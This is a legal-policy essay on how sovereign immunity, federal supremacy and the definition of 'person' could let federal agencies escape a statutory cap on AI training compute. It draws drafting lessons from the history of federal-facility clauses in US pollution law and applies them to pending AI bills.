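# Waivers of sovereign immunity in environmental law as a model for binding government AI compute

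## Why a training cap may not reach the government's own computers

Sovereign immunity is the rule that nobody can sue the United States, or make it pay, unless Congress has consented. A statute giving that consent is a waiver, and courts read waivers narrowly. American pollution law contains many of them. From 1959 onward, Congress told federal agencies in increasingly firm language to follow the same pollution rules as everyone else, but the agencies' lawyers kept finding loopholes. A legal limit on training AI models would raise the same drafting problem because the government owns large computers.

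Suppose Congress bans any training run above 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and an agency then starts a bigger one on its own cluster, a large group of AI chips that it owns and uses for its own work. A company that did this could expect a court order and a fine. The agency might have broken no law, or broken one that nobody can enforce against it. Whether the ban applies to the agency, and whether anyone can enforce it, depends on four legal rules that people often lump together as "immunity."

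### What the cap counts

A training cap is a legal limit on the compute that a developer may use to train one AI model. Training compute is measured in FLOP (floating-point operations), the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. FLOP per second measures how fast a chip or cluster works. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled. FLOP per second would then be the car's speed. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) gives 10²⁵ FLOP for a training run and 10²⁰ FLOP per second for a cluster as typical figures in regulatory proposals. A cluster that sustained 10²⁰ FLOP per second would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 28 hours and 10²⁶ in under twelve days, so an enforcer might have very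 little time to catch a run in progress.

A training cap uses the number of operations as a proxy for what a model can do, since more training compute generally means a more capable model. Compute is also a practical legal measure because all training requires it, a developer can estimate the total before starting, and an inspector can check it afterwards. Runs near the frontier cost millions of dollars, so a high cap does not affect universities and small firms. Al Ramiah and colleagues considered testing models for dangerous abilities instead, but rejected that as the main trigger because tests miss failures that nobody thought to test for.

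Training compute also has weaknesses as a measure, and a cap based on it would share them. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites an estimate that better algorithms have had the same effect as doubling the compute budget roughly every nine months. At that pace, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP on the day of enactment would take about a sixteenth as much after three years, or four doublings, and an agency could reach it without going near the cap. There is also no standard way to count training compute. Most estimates cover only the final "pre-training" run, in which a model learns from a large general dataset, but the EU's AI Act of 2024 also counts the compute used for later refinement and for generating artificial training data.

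For these reasons, the article recommends using a compute threshold to trigger closer scrutiny. The EU set its threshold for that purpose, as did President Biden in a 2023 executive order that President Trump later revoked. A flat ban relies more heavily on the threshold than this kind of filter does.

### Four barriers

The most basic problem is that the cap may not cover agencies at all. Prohibitions often begin "no person may", and courts presume that "person" excludes the federal government unless the statute's definition or context indicates otherwise. The Supreme Court applied that presumption in *Return Mail v. Postal Service* (2019, reproduced on FindLaw), holding that the Postal Service was not a "person" entitled to challenge a company's patent before the Patent Office. The Court also looked to the Dictionary Act, which sets default definitions for federal statutes and omits the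 federal government from its list of persons, as Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Return Mail, Inc. v. Postal Service* notes.

The Postal Service had argued that this presumption stems from sovereign immunity and should weaken when an agency is seeking a benefit rather than being sued. The majority disagreed, citing earlier cases in which immunity played no part. Whether a rule covers the government is therefore a separate question from whether the government can be sued. Congress could consent to every kind of lawsuit and still have written a rule that doesn't apply to agencies. If the ban provided only that "no person" may exceed 10²⁶ FLOP, a training run by an agency's own staff would probably be lawful. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of a September 2026 bill, uses "no person or entity", which is broader but still does not name the government.

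Congress can close this gap by naming federal agencies in the statute, as it did in 1977 when it added "any agency, department, or instrumentality of the United States" to the Clean Air Act's definition of "person". The U.S. Department of Justice's *Administrative Assessment of Civil Penalties Against Federal Agencies* (1997) concluded that this left no doubt that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could use its enforcement powers against other agencies. In 1994 the Justice Department had found no comparable words in the Fair Housing Act and concluded that the Department of Housing and Urban Development could not bring enforcement proceedings against other agencies.

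The government owns contractor-operated laboratories, but a company or university runs them day to day under contract. A company is plainly a "person", so the cap could apply to a cluster's operator but not to its owner.

Federal supremacy is a different obstacle that concerns the states. Under the Constitution, a state may not regulate federal activities without permission from Congress, and in *Hancock v. Train* (1976) the U.S. Supreme Court required that permission to be "clear and unambiguous". Kentucky had asked federal facilities to apply for state air-pollution permits: Army bases, two Tennessee Valley Authority power plants, and a uranium enrichment plant at Paducah that Union Carbide ran under contract. The federal operators offered the data requested on the application forms but declined to apply.

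Everyone agreed that the Clean Air Act bound these sites to Kentucky's emission limits, since Congress had ordered agencies to comply with state "requirements respecting control and abatement of air pollution". But the Court held that a permit was not clearly one of those requirements. It rejected Kentucky's argument that permits were the state's only administrative means of enforcing the limits, and that the duty to meet them was meaningless without permits. By the same reasoning, a state that required a licence for every large AI cluster could not demand one from a federal laboratory inside its borders unless Congress had clearly agreed.

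Breen (1985), in *Federal Supremacy and Sovereign Immunity Waivers in Federal Environmental Law*, calls sovereign immunity the "procedural first cousin" of supremacy. Supremacy limits whose rules apply to a federal site, while immunity limits what a court may do about a breach. The leading pollution case is *United States Department of Energy v. Ohio* (1992), in the Environmental Law Reporter. Ohio sued the Energy Department, seeking $250,000 in civil penalties for past violations of water and hazardous-waste law at the department's uranium-processing plant at Fernald. The department conceded that it needed permits and that a court could fine it to force future compliance with an order (a coercive fine). It denied that anyone could fine it for a past violation (a punitive fine), and the Supreme Court agreed.

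The Court held that Congress had opened the government to suit under both statutes but not to punitive fines. Ohio had a reasonable argument for fines, since both statutes let citizens sue any "person", expressly including the United States, and then told courts to apply the usual civil penalties. But the penalty sections used the ordinary definition of "person", which listed states and cities and omitted the United States. Immunity from such fines would matter a great deal for a training cap. If an agency's run crossed the limit last year and finished in a month, an order to stop would come too late, and a court could not fine the agency without an explicit waiver.

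The remaining barrier arises when one federal agency tries to enforce the law against another. In 1988 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed to fine the Air Force $102,500 for allegedly failing to adequately report a radioactive spill at an Ohio base. The Air Force objected, and the dispute went to the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law. The resulting opinion, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Constitutionality of Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Imposition of Civil Penalties* (1989), concluded that lawsuits between two federal agencies are "not generally justiciable", meaning that courts generally cannot decide them. Courts hear only real disputes between different parties, and on this view two agencies under one president are the same party.

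The commission could still issue its order, as long as the president had the chance to review it. But only the Attorney General could sue to collect the money, and the opinion concluded that the executive branch should settle the matter internally. It applied the same reasoning to "independent" agencies, whose heads the president cannot freely remove. So if a federal AI regulator ordered the Defense Department to halt a training run and the department refused, the regulator would have to ask the White House to resolve the dispute.

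This is the executive branch's own account, and the Supreme Court has heard some cases that look like exceptions. In *United States v. ICC* (1949), the government challenged an order of its own Interstate Commerce Commission, and in *United States v. Nixon* (1974), a special prosecutor enforced a subpoena against the president. The Justice Department's explanation is that the parties with a real stake were the railroads in the first case and Nixon, as a private individual, in the second. That reasoning would do little to help an AI regulator act against an agency that runs its own cluster. It might help more at a contractor-operated laboratory, where the regulator could proceed against the company.

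### What a waiver can remove

Congress can waive both supremacy and immunity, but it must do so unambiguously, because courts resolve any ambiguity in the government's favour. After *Hancock* and the Ohio case, the waiver must name permits as well as limits, and punitive fines as well as coercive ones.

A waiver of sovereign immunity lets someone enforce a duty against the government, but Congress must first create that duty in separate language. It can do so by including federal agencies in the statute's definition of "person" or by adding a federal-facility clause, which makes federal agencies and their sites obey the statute's rules. Drafters usually put the duty and the waiver in the same section, which probably explains some of the confusion between them.

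If the Justice Department is right, even a perfect waiver would not let one federal agency sue another, because the bar on such suits rests on the president's authority over subordinates and the constitutional limits on the courts. A regulator inside the executive branch can still investigate another agency and assess a penalty against it, as the Justice Department accepted for EPA in 1997. But it cannot go to court if the other agency refuses to comply. Congress can work around this by giving someone outside the executive branch the right to sue.

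### Why pollution law, and where the comparison fails

Al Ramiah and colleagues look mainly to international precedents, such as the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons, which govern what states owe one another. American pollution law is a closer match for the narrower problem of a government binding its own agencies, but extending it from uranium plants to computing clusters is an inference that no court has yet tested.

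A government computing cluster is physically fairly similar to the federal facilities that environmental law regulates. Breen, who had advised the Army on environmental compliance, put the number of those facilities at about 20,000 and reported that $506 million was spent in fiscal 1982 to reduce their pollution. Some, like Paducah and Fernald, were large industrial plants that did nuclear work, some of it secret. A government cluster is also a fixed site with a measurable quantity to regulate, and its owner may have reasons to keep outsiders away.

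The legal history is even more useful, because Congress revised the law repeatedly and a drafter can see which words failed and read the courts' reasons. The 1955 air-pollution law contained nothing about federal compliance. In 1959 Congress asked agencies to cooperate "to the extent practicable". By 1970 a Senate committee was calling them "notoriously laggard", and Congress changed the request to "shall comply". In 1977, after *Hancock*, it added permits and other procedural duties. The Federal Facility Compliance Act of 1992 (the 1992 Act) then exposed agencies to civil penalties under the main hazardous-waste statute, according to EPA's *Resource Conservation and Recovery Act (RCRA) and Federal Facilities*.

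The analogy between pollution law and a training cap has one large mismatch, which concerns enforcement. The federal government wrote most of the pollution rules, but Breen describes state and local governments as their most important enforcers. The waivers were designed largely to let those governments enforce the rules against federal facilities. Even then, enforcement was difficult. The editors of Breen's article recall that the District of Columbia was nearly powerless against the federal plant that supplied electricity to Congress's offices.

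The main AI proposals in Congress leave enforcement to the federal government. The Sanders–Casar bill would create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would use a compute threshold to decide which developers must submit models for testing. The testing programme would be inside the Energy Department, which owns laboratories itself, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. A House discussion draft would go further by freezing state AI laws for three years, as Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports.

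If the cap is purely federal, supremacy is mostly not an obstacle, because no state is trying to regulate anyone. The main obstacle is then the bar on suits between agencies, which is also the only one a waiver cannot lift. A clause copied from pollution law would therefore do little unless Congress also let states or private parties sue, as pollution law does.

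## How federal agencies avoided pollution rules until 1992

Congress first ordered federal agencies to obey pollution law in 1970 and was still rewriting the order in 1992, usually because its wording was too general. Congress would subject agencies to "requirements" or "sanctions", a state would try to require a permit or impose a fine, and the government's lawyers would argue that the word did not clearly cover it. The Supreme Court agreed with them in 1976 and again in 1992. Its opinions are useful to anyone drafting a similar waiver because the justices went through the statutes phrase by phrase and explained what wording was missing.

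### Permits

Kentucky's permit rule covered government agencies, so nobody disputed that it applied to the Army under state law. The parties disagreed about whether Congress had allowed Kentucky to apply it when the Clean Air Act of 1970 ordered federal agencies to meet state "requirements" to the same extent as any person.

In *Hancock v. Train*, the U.S. Supreme Court began by distinguishing permits from emission limits. A base could operate under an emission limit as long as it complied. Under Kentucky's rule, however, a base that met every limit still had to close if it had no permit, so a state official could in effect have shut down Fort Knox. Justice Byron White, writing for seven of the nine justices, wanted an unmistakable sign that Congress had agreed to give states that power.

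In Hancock v. Train (1976), the Supreme Court found no clear statement in the Clean Air Act that federal agencies needed state permits. Congress had written "requirements", not "all requirements", and had not mentioned the state plans that contained the permit rules. The words "to the same extent that any person" established how fully agencies had to comply, but not which rules applied to them.

The drafting history did not help Kentucky either. The House bill required agencies to meet "emission standards", while the Senate bill used "requirements". The committee that merged the bills chose the Senate's word without indicating that it had resolved a disagreement. White thought the two terms probably meant the same thing, because a committee giving the states power over federal bases would have said so.

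The Act let states sue federal sites only under its citizen-suit section, which covered emission limits and timetables but not state permit rules. White doubted that Congress would have created a duty to hold a permit without giving the states a way to enforce it.

He accepted that states might manage air pollution less well without permits for federal sites. He also wrote that the Court might have agreed with Kentucky if the question had been whether its reading was reasonable. This is probably the most important passage in the opinion for a drafter, because it shows that a sensible reading that fits the statute's purpose can still lose if Congress did not spell it out. Justices Potter Stewart and William Rehnquist dissented, siding with an appeals court that had read the same clause in Alabama's favour.

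The U.S. Supreme Court applied the same test to water pollution in *EPA v. State Water Resources Control Board* (1976), usually called *EPA v. California*, which it decided the same day. The states had more support in the statute this time, because the 1972 water law expressly created a permit system. Everyone agreed that federal sites needed a permit, but California and Washington State wanted to issue those permits themselves, while EPA insisted on keeping that authority.

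The water law also ordered agencies to pay "reasonable service charges". The states argued that this meant permit fees, which Congress would not have required of agencies that did not need state permits. White replied that the phrase could just as well mean charges for treating sewage. A member of the Senate committee behind the bill had said in 1974 that the phrase referred to permit fees, but by then the law was nearly two years old and the case was already in the courts. His statement did not change the result.

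In a footnote, White observed that federal agencies were not "persons" under the water law. An agency that discharged waste without a permit was therefore out of compliance, but its discharge was not "unlawful". The section that let EPA issue orders and sue violators also referred to "persons". This gap in the definition made little difference in 1976, but in 1992 it prevented Ohio from collecting its fines.

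### The repairs of 1976 and 1977

White ended both opinions by noting that Congress could amend the law if it wanted agencies to hold state permits. Congress responded within months. In October 1976 it passed RCRA, the hazardous-waste statute, which required agencies to comply with "all" federal, state and local requirements, "both substantive and procedural". The statute specifically listed permits, along with reporting duties, injunctions (court orders to do or stop doing something) and the sanctions courts use to enforce injunctions.

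In 1977, the U.S. Congress revised the federal-facility clauses of the Clean Air Act and the water law now known as the Clean Water Act. The new water clause subjected agencies to "requirements, administrative authority, and process and sanctions" and covered procedural rules of every kind.

The water clause also included a puzzling sentence about fines. Under it, the United States was liable "only" for two kinds of civil penalty: those "arising under Federal law", and those that a state or local court used to make an agency obey its orders. At oral argument in the Ohio case, the government's lawyer, James Feldman, said that a conference committee had added the sentence. It was in neither chamber's bill, and he knew of no record explaining what the committee meant.

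These changes largely settled whether agencies needed permits, and the Energy Department no longer contested that point in the Ohio case. But the changes left it much less clear what would happen to an agency that broke the rules.

### The weapons plants

The Energy Department had meanwhile tried to exempt its nuclear weapons plants from RCRA altogether. The test case concerned Y-12, a plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, that made and assembled weapons components. In May 1983 the department admitted that the plant had released two million pounds of mercury between 1950 and 1977. Two environmental groups, the Legal Environmental Assistance Foundation (LEAF) and the Natural Resources Defense Council, sued the department.

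The department relied on a section of RCRA that exempted any "activity or substance" already subject to the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, except where applying RCRA was "not inconsistent" with that act's requirements. The department argued that the two systems were inconsistent as a whole, so RCRA did not apply to its plants at all. Atomic energy law gave the states no say over federal plants, let the department set its own waste standards and kept weapons information secret, while RCRA gave powers to EPA and the states and required access to sites and records.

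EPA wanted to compare the statutes one rule at a time. If a RCRA rule conflicted with a specific requirement of atomic energy law, the department could ignore that rule but would have to obey the rest.

The Justice Department's environmental lawyers asked for an internal opinion on the dispute. The department's *Application of the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act* (1984) supported EPA's position. It noted that much of the disputed waste was chemical waste from ordinary industrial processes such as metalworking and electroplating. The Energy Department already accepted that the Clean Water Act applied to the same plants, and it had mostly settled conflicts by negotiating with EPA. For hazardous waste, however, the Energy Department had issued an internal order to follow EPA's rules only "to the extent practicable". Congress had used the same phrase in the voluntary air-pollution scheme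 it abandoned in 1970.

The opinion still let the department disregard a RCRA rule that conflicted with a direct command in the Atomic Energy Act, such as the restrictions on disclosing weapons data. The department could also disregard a rule if compliance would prevent it from carrying out authorised nuclear work, or would conflict with an operational need unique to producing nuclear material. A state could not shut a plant for breaking a rule in any of these categories.

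Two months later, in *LEAF v. Hodel*, a federal court ruled that RCRA did apply to Y-12. The GAO, Congress's audit office, later wrote that after the ruling the department had to obey RCRA unless doing so was inconsistent with atomic energy law, and that RCRA still did not cover certain nuclear materials.

The dispute then turned to whether RCRA covered particular wastes. At Rocky Flats, a weapons plant in Colorado, the department was storing hazardous waste mixed with other material. A federal court held that RCRA covered the whole mixture, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Sierra Club v. Department of Energy* (1990). Sixteen months later, and seven years after the Y-12 ruling, the same court found that the department had stored mixed residues without a permit and ordered it to get one, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Sierra Club v. Department of Energy* (1991).

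A training cap could easily run into the same problem. If Congress exempted any activity "subject to" a national-security statute, an agency could claim that the exemption covered a whole cluster, even if only some of the work on it was secret. A safer exemption would require the agency to name the specific rule it cannot follow and the specific legal duty that prevents it from complying.

### Fines for past violations

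Ohio sued the Energy Department over the Fernald uranium plant in 1986. According to the opinions in the Environmental Law Reporter, the department admitted that it had contaminated the soil, air and surface water with radioactive material, and that it had exceeded some of the limits in its water permit. It had no RCRA permit when the suit began. The two sides settled almost everything, including the size of the penalty, $250,000, and left the courts to decide whether the department had to pay it.

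The department had conceded liability only for coercive fines, which an agency can avoid by obeying the court's order. Ohio wanted a punitive fine, which the department would owe even if it had since fixed the problem.

Ohio relied on the citizen-suit section and the federal-facility clause of both the Clean Water Act and RCRA. The trial judge thought all four provisions allowed the fine. The appeals court held that the Clean Water Act's federal-facility clause and RCRA's citizen-suit section allowed it, but that RCRA's federal-facility clause did not. It did not decide whether the Clean Water Act's citizen-suit section did. Another appeals court had already held that the Clean Water Act's federal-facility clause did not allow such fines.

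In the Supreme Court, the argument over the citizen-suit sections was about the meaning of "person". These sections added the United States in brackets after "any person", but the general definition that governed penalties left it out. Ohio argued that the bracketed words also applied to penalties.

Justice David Souter, writing for the majority, accepted that this was plausible but rejected it because, elsewhere in the same statutes, Congress had used words like "for the purpose of this section" when it wanted a special definition of "person" to govern a whole section. Congress had not done so here, so he concluded that the bracketed words let people sue the government but did not let courts fine it.

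White, now in dissent, thought this reading was far too clever. The Clean Water Act's general definitions applied "except as otherwise specifically provided", and he thought the bracketed words naming the United States as a possible defendant were an obvious exception. The same section provided for civil penalties, and he could not imagine a clearer waiver.

The word "sanctions" in the water law's federal-facility clause raised a similar problem. In everyday legal usage it includes punitive fines, as Feldman admitted at the oral argument. But Congress had written "process and sanctions", and "process" usually refers to court procedures and the enforcement of court orders. Feldman argued that "sanctions" therefore meant the coercive penalties courts use to enforce those orders, and one justice remarked, "It's wonderful to know that Congress can draft with such subtlety." Souter later drew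 the same inference.

The majority had more difficulty with the 1977 sentence. It made the United States liable for "civil penalties arising under Federal law", which suggested that some such penalties existed. Souter admitted that he could not say what Congress had in mind. Congress might have been providing for a future amendment, or a drafter might have believed that a waiver already existed. "Perhaps someone was careless," he wrote. He resolved the doubt in the government's favour because the statute clearly allowed coercive fines but only implied punitive ones.

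RCRA's federal-facility clause was the easiest of the four. Ohio argued that "all requirements" included penalties, and that Congress had added "all" to answer *Hancock*. *State of Ohio v. United States Department of Energy*, the U.S. Department of Justice's 1991 memorandum to the Court, replied that Congress had answered *Hancock* only on the point Kentucky had lost, by adding a reference to permits. It also pointed out that Ohio's argument was inconsistent with its position in the water case, where Ohio said that "sanctions" covered fines. Congress would have had no reason to add "sanctions" to the Clean Water Act if "requirements" already covered them.

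Souter also based his narrow reading of RCRA on the examples its clause gave of what agencies had to accept: permits, reporting, injunctions and the means of enforcing injunctions. Every example concerned present or future compliance, and none involved fines for past violations. He called this omission "powerful evidence" that Congress had not meant to include such fines.

All nine justices agreed on RCRA's federal-facility clause. The Court divided six to three on the other three provisions, with Justices Harry Blackmun and John Paul Stevens joining White's dissent.

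### Who had the better argument

The dissent reads the Clean Water Act's phrase "civil penalties arising under Federal law" more naturally than the majority, which left it with no clear function. Ohio's lawyer, Jack Van Kley, pointed out at oral argument that on the government's reading nobody, not even EPA, could obtain civil penalties from an agency for past violations. It would have been odd for Congress to regulate a kind of liability that did not exist.

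But the majority had a good technical reply. The sentence's wording, that the United States is liable "only" for certain penalties, reads more like a limit on a waiver than a waiver. Even if it did waive immunity, someone would still need legal authority to impose the fine. The only federal authority was the penalty section, which applied to "persons", so Congress had arguably consented to penalties that no statute allowed anyone to impose.

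The dissent was weaker on penalties under state law. Ohio's own statute set these penalties, and the money would have gone to Ohio instead of the federal treasury. White argued that they still "arose under" federal law because EPA approved and closely supervised the state's programme. At oral argument, several justices had found this reading strained, and one suggested that it would let Ohio bring every suit for such penalties in federal court. Souter added that even if the two readings of "arising under" were equally likely, the rule on waivers would decide the question in the government's favour.

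The two sides disagreed partly because White asked what Congress most likely meant, while Souter asked whether it had left any real room for doubt. Under Souter's test, the disagreement among the lower courts was already a bad sign for Ohio.

Four justices sat on both the 1976 and the 1992 cases, and all four changed sides on how much immunity Congress had waived. White, Blackmun and Stevens ruled against the states on permits in 1976, but in 1992 they favoured the states on fines under three of the four provisions. Rehnquist, who had sided with the states in 1976, joined the majority against Ohio. White evidently thought the 1977 wording met the clear-statement test he had set in *Hancock*. Since even he could be wrong about what would satisfy that test, a drafter should not count on a court to fill gaps in a waiver.

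The justices also disagreed about whether punitive fines were necessary. Ohio said agencies would not comply without them. Souter replied that an agency was unlikely to defy an injunction backed by daily fines, which could cost just as much. White cited official findings that federal sites violated the Clean Water Act twice as often as private industry. Van Kley said some agencies had offered Ohio money on condition that it not call the payment a civil penalty, which suggests the label mattered to them. Justice Antonin Scalia doubted that it did, saying most administrators he knew were not "terribly embarrassable people".

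Souter's reply works better for pollution than it would for a cap on AI training. A waste pit leaks until it is repaired, so a judge can order repairs and fine the agency until it makes them. Once a training run has ended, a judge could perhaps order the agency to delete the model or stop using it, and enforce that order with coercive fines, but only if the statute allowed such an order.

### The 1992 Act

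Congress was working on a new waiver before the Court ruled. In December 1991 Feldman told the justices that Congress had recently passed amendments to RCRA's federal-facility clause that would "clearly and unambiguously" allow civil penalties, although it had not yet settled on a final version. This probably helped his case, because the vaguer 1976 wording looked even less like a clear waiver by comparison.

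Many states wanted this change. Attorneys general from more than two dozen states supported Ohio in its case, as did the National Governors' Association and the Natural Resources Defense Council, according to the list of briefs in FindLaw's copy of the opinion. One of the attorneys general was Connecticut's Richard Blumenthal, who later co-sponsored the AI testing bill with Josh Hawley as a senator. The Energy and Justice departments had opposed fines all the way to the Supreme Court.

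The Court ruled on 21 April 1992, and President George H. W. Bush signed the Federal Facility Compliance Act that October. The Act made agencies liable for punitive and coercive fines under RCRA. It did not change the Clean Water Act, so the Court's reading of that statute still applied.

Suppose a training cap provided only that federal agencies "shall comply with all requirements of this Act". Under these cases, an agency would probably have to stay under the compute limit, but it could argue that it owed no fine for a run it had already finished. If the drafter left out "all", the agency might also dispute its duty to register a cluster or give notice of a run.

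A waiver should name each duty and each penalty, because a partial list can weaken the case for penalties it omits. RCRA gave court orders and permits as examples but omitted fines, which strengthened the case against them. A drafter who lists registration, inspections and orders to stop also needs to list fines for completed runs. The drafter should also define "person" to include the United States throughout the statute, including in the section that sets the penalties.

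## Wording that covers agencies and the contractors who run their laboratories

By 1992 Congress had spent more than twenty years learning which wordings federal agencies could argue did not bind them. The RCRA clause that resulted is the natural starting point for drafting a training cap that covers government clusters. Much of it would carry over well, but a few phrases would cause trouble, and the other pollution statutes sometimes have better versions of them.

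### The hazardous-waste clause, phrase by phrase

RCRA's federal-facility clause, section 6001 (42 U.S.C. § 6961), applies to "each department, agency, and instrumentality of the executive, legislative, and judicial branches". "Instrumentality" covers bodies that the government owns but runs outside the ordinary departments, such as the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal power company whose plants Kentucky tried to regulate in *Hancock*. This may be the most useful of the three nouns for AI, because a president could set up a national AI project as a government corporation, and a clause that mentioned only departments and agencies would invite a dispute about whether it applied.

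The clause then limits its coverage to a body that either has "jurisdiction over" a waste site or engages in any activity "resulting, or which may result," in the disposal or management of waste. Applied to computing, the first test would cover an agency that owns a cluster on which someone else trains a model. The second would cover an agency that rents all its chips from a cloud company, which a clause limited to agencies that "own or operate" a cluster would miss. The words "may result" are also useful because they cover an agency before anything has gone wrong. If a large cluster can pass 10²⁶ FLOP in under twelve days, the regulator needs authority over an agency that is still preparing its run.

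The Safe Drinking Water Act has narrower triggers. Its clause, in the U.S. Code section *Federal agencies*, covers only agencies that own or operate a public water system or a facility in a "wellhead protection area" (the land around a public well), or that fall into a few other categories. A training cap that covered only agencies with a cluster above a certain size would have a similar gap, since an agency could avoid the cap by spreading one run across several smaller sites.

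The next words are "shall be subject to, and comply with". The 1970 air-pollution law required agencies only to "comply". An agency can comply by itself, while "subject to" suggests that someone else may apply the rule to it. This was the issue in *Hancock*, where the federal sites accepted Kentucky's limits but not its permits.

Agencies must obey "all" requirements, "both substantive and procedural". A substantive rule, such as the cap itself, limits what an agency may do. A procedural rule requires it to apply for a licence, give notice of a run or keep records of how it used its chips. But the requirements must also be ones "respecting control and abatement" of waste, which gives an agency another way to avoid a rule. It can accept that the rule is a requirement but deny that it concerns waste. If a cap's clause covered requirements "respecting the training of AI models", an agency could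 similarly deny that the clause covered a rule on securing a finished model against theft or on reporting chip purchases. For a federal cap, the simplest solution is to bind agencies to "this Act".

The 1992 Act kept the list of examples that had hurt Ohio's case, but Congress added a sentence providing that requirements "include, but are not limited to" administrative orders and fines. That phrase makes it much harder for a court to infer, as Justice Souter had, that a missing example is excluded.

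Congress also clarified the phrase "reasonable service charges". In 1976 the states had argued that it covered permit fees, and lost. RCRA now lists fees for processing permits, reviewing plans, and inspecting and monitoring sites, plus any other charge that does not discriminate against the government. In 2011 Congress clarified the same phrase in the Clean Water Act by adding a subsection, printed in the U.S. Code's *Title 33—Navigation and Navigable Waters* (2014), under which certain stormwater charges qualify as reasonable service charges even if a city calls them a tax. An AI regulator funded by licence fees would need a waiver that names those fees.

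The last coverage phrase requires agencies to obey the rules "in the same manner, and to the same extent, as any person". An agency therefore cannot demand looser rules than a company gets, nor can a regulator use the phrase to impose stricter ones on the agency.

Equal treatment works only if there is a private party to compare the agency with. Chemical companies store solvents much as weapons plants do, but a weapons laboratory that trains a model on classified data could argue that no company does anything comparable. The phrase "in the same manner" also helps little where the rule for companies takes a form that an agency cannot use. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Sanders–Casar bill would eventually require any company that builds or sells advanced AI to have a charter from a new federal department. If only companies can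 hold a charter, the phrase leaves an agency's position unclear, and the drafter would have to say what an agency needs instead.

The phrase "any person" also has a small flaw. Since 1992, RCRA's definition of "person" has included federal agencies, so the clause now requires agencies to obey the rules to the same extent as a group that includes them. This is unlikely to confuse a court, but three of the other statutes avoid the problem by comparing agencies with "any nongovernmental entity".

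### How the other pollution statutes differ

The table compares the five clauses. "All three branches" means every department, agency and instrumentality of the executive, legislative and judicial branches.

| Statute | Bodies covered | Rules they must obey | Compared with | Immunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCRA, section 6001 | All three branches, if they control a waste site or do anything that may lead to waste disposal or management | All federal, state, interstate and local requirements, "both substantive and procedural" | "any person" | The United States "expressly waives any immunity" |
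| Clean Air Act, section 118 | All three branches, if they control any property or facility or may discharge air pollutants; also their officers, agents and employees | All requirements, "administrative authority, and process and sanctions" | "any nongovernmental entity" | Applies "notwithstanding any immunity" |
| Clean Water Act, section 313 | As in the Clean Air Act, but for discharge or runoff into water; staff only when on official duties | As in the Clean Air Act | "any nongovernmental entity" | Applies "notwithstanding any immunity", but limits civil penalties |
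| Safe Drinking Water Act, section 1447 | All three branches, if they fall into one of several listed categories | All requirements, substantive and procedural | Any person | Express waiver, close to RCRA's |
| Superfund law, section 120 | All three branches, with no further test | "this chapter", and state cleanup laws at some sites | "any nongovernmental entity" | Names liability for cleanup costs; no separate waiver sentence |

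The U.S. Code's *Control of pollution from Federal facilities* contains the air clause, which closely matches the water clause and uses the same catch-all, "any other requirement whatsoever". But the Clean Air Act's general definition of "person" names federal agencies and the Clean Water Act's does not, which helped the Energy Department avoid Ohio's water-pollution fine. A drafter could copy all of section 313, the water clause, into an AI statute and still lose in court if the statute's general definition of "person" omitted federal agencies.

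The Superfund law, which governs the cleanup of old toxic sites, is probably the best model for a purely federal cap. Its clause, in the U.S. Code section *Federal facilities*, requires agencies to be "subject to, and comply with, this chapter", both procedurally and substantively, "including liability". It does not need to list the kinds of requirement it covers or set a test based on what the agency owns or does. The other four clauses are longer largely because they must cover state and local rules, which Congress did not write.

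It also forbids agencies to adopt or use cleanup guidelines that are inconsistent with EPA's. A clause like this would have ruled out the Energy Department's old order, which required following EPA's hazardous-waste rules only where practicable. A training cap needs the same protection, because an agency that wrote its own counting rules could report a total below the cap by leaving out the compute it used to generate training data or refine a model.

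The Superfund clause excuses agencies from rules on bonding, insurance and financial responsibility, presumably because the Treasury covers their liabilities. State cleanup laws apply to federal sites only if the sites are not on EPA's National Priorities List, and a state may not hold those sites to a stricter standard than nonfederal sites.

### Making an agency a "person"

*Return Mail*, the 2019 case in which the Postal Service could not challenge a patent because it was not a "person", also shows that context may do little to help a court decide whether that word includes the government. The patent statutes use "person" in many places, sometimes plainly including the government, since federal agencies can hold patents, and sometimes plainly excluding it. The Postal Service argued that the word should also include the government in the provisions on challenges. Justice Sonia Sotomayor,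 writing for six justices, answered that this mixed usage was not the affirmative sign needed to overcome the presumption that "person" excludes the government. The Postal Service could therefore be a "person" when it applied for a patent but not when it challenged someone else's.

For hazardous waste, Section 103 of the *Federal Facility Compliance Act of 1992* avoids this kind of guesswork by adding "each department, agency, and instrumentality of the United States" to RCRA's general definition of "person". The placement matters as much as the wording, because the general definition applies wherever the statute uses the word, including in the sections on prohibitions and penalties. The bracketed words Ohio relied on without success appeared only in the citizen-suit sections.

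Congress had used similar wording elsewhere in the same chapter. The federal-facility clause for medical waste, also titled *Federal facilities* in the U.S. Code, treats "person" as including every federal department, agency and instrumentality.

Changing the general definition of "person" to include agencies has side effects, because statutes give persons rights as well as duties. If any person may apply for a licence or challenge the regulator's decisions in court, an agency can do the same. This might be acceptable, but the drafter should check every use of the word before changing its definition.

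A ban on possession would be harder to handle. If no "person" may possess a dangerous model, and "person" includes agencies, a regulator that seized such a model as evidence would be breaking the law. The federal criminal statute on chemical weapons addresses the equivalent problem by letting federal agencies keep the weapons until they destroy them. An AI statute could have a similarly narrow exception for custody.

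### Who the current AI proposals cover

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), the Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill, applies as introduced to systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its duties fall on a "covered" developer, meaning "a person that designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" such a system for use in interstate or foreign commerce, including anyone who takes steps to start a training run. The bill defines fifteen terms, but not "person." A court would therefore apply the usual presumption that the word excludes the government, and an agency's cluster would probably be outside the bill.

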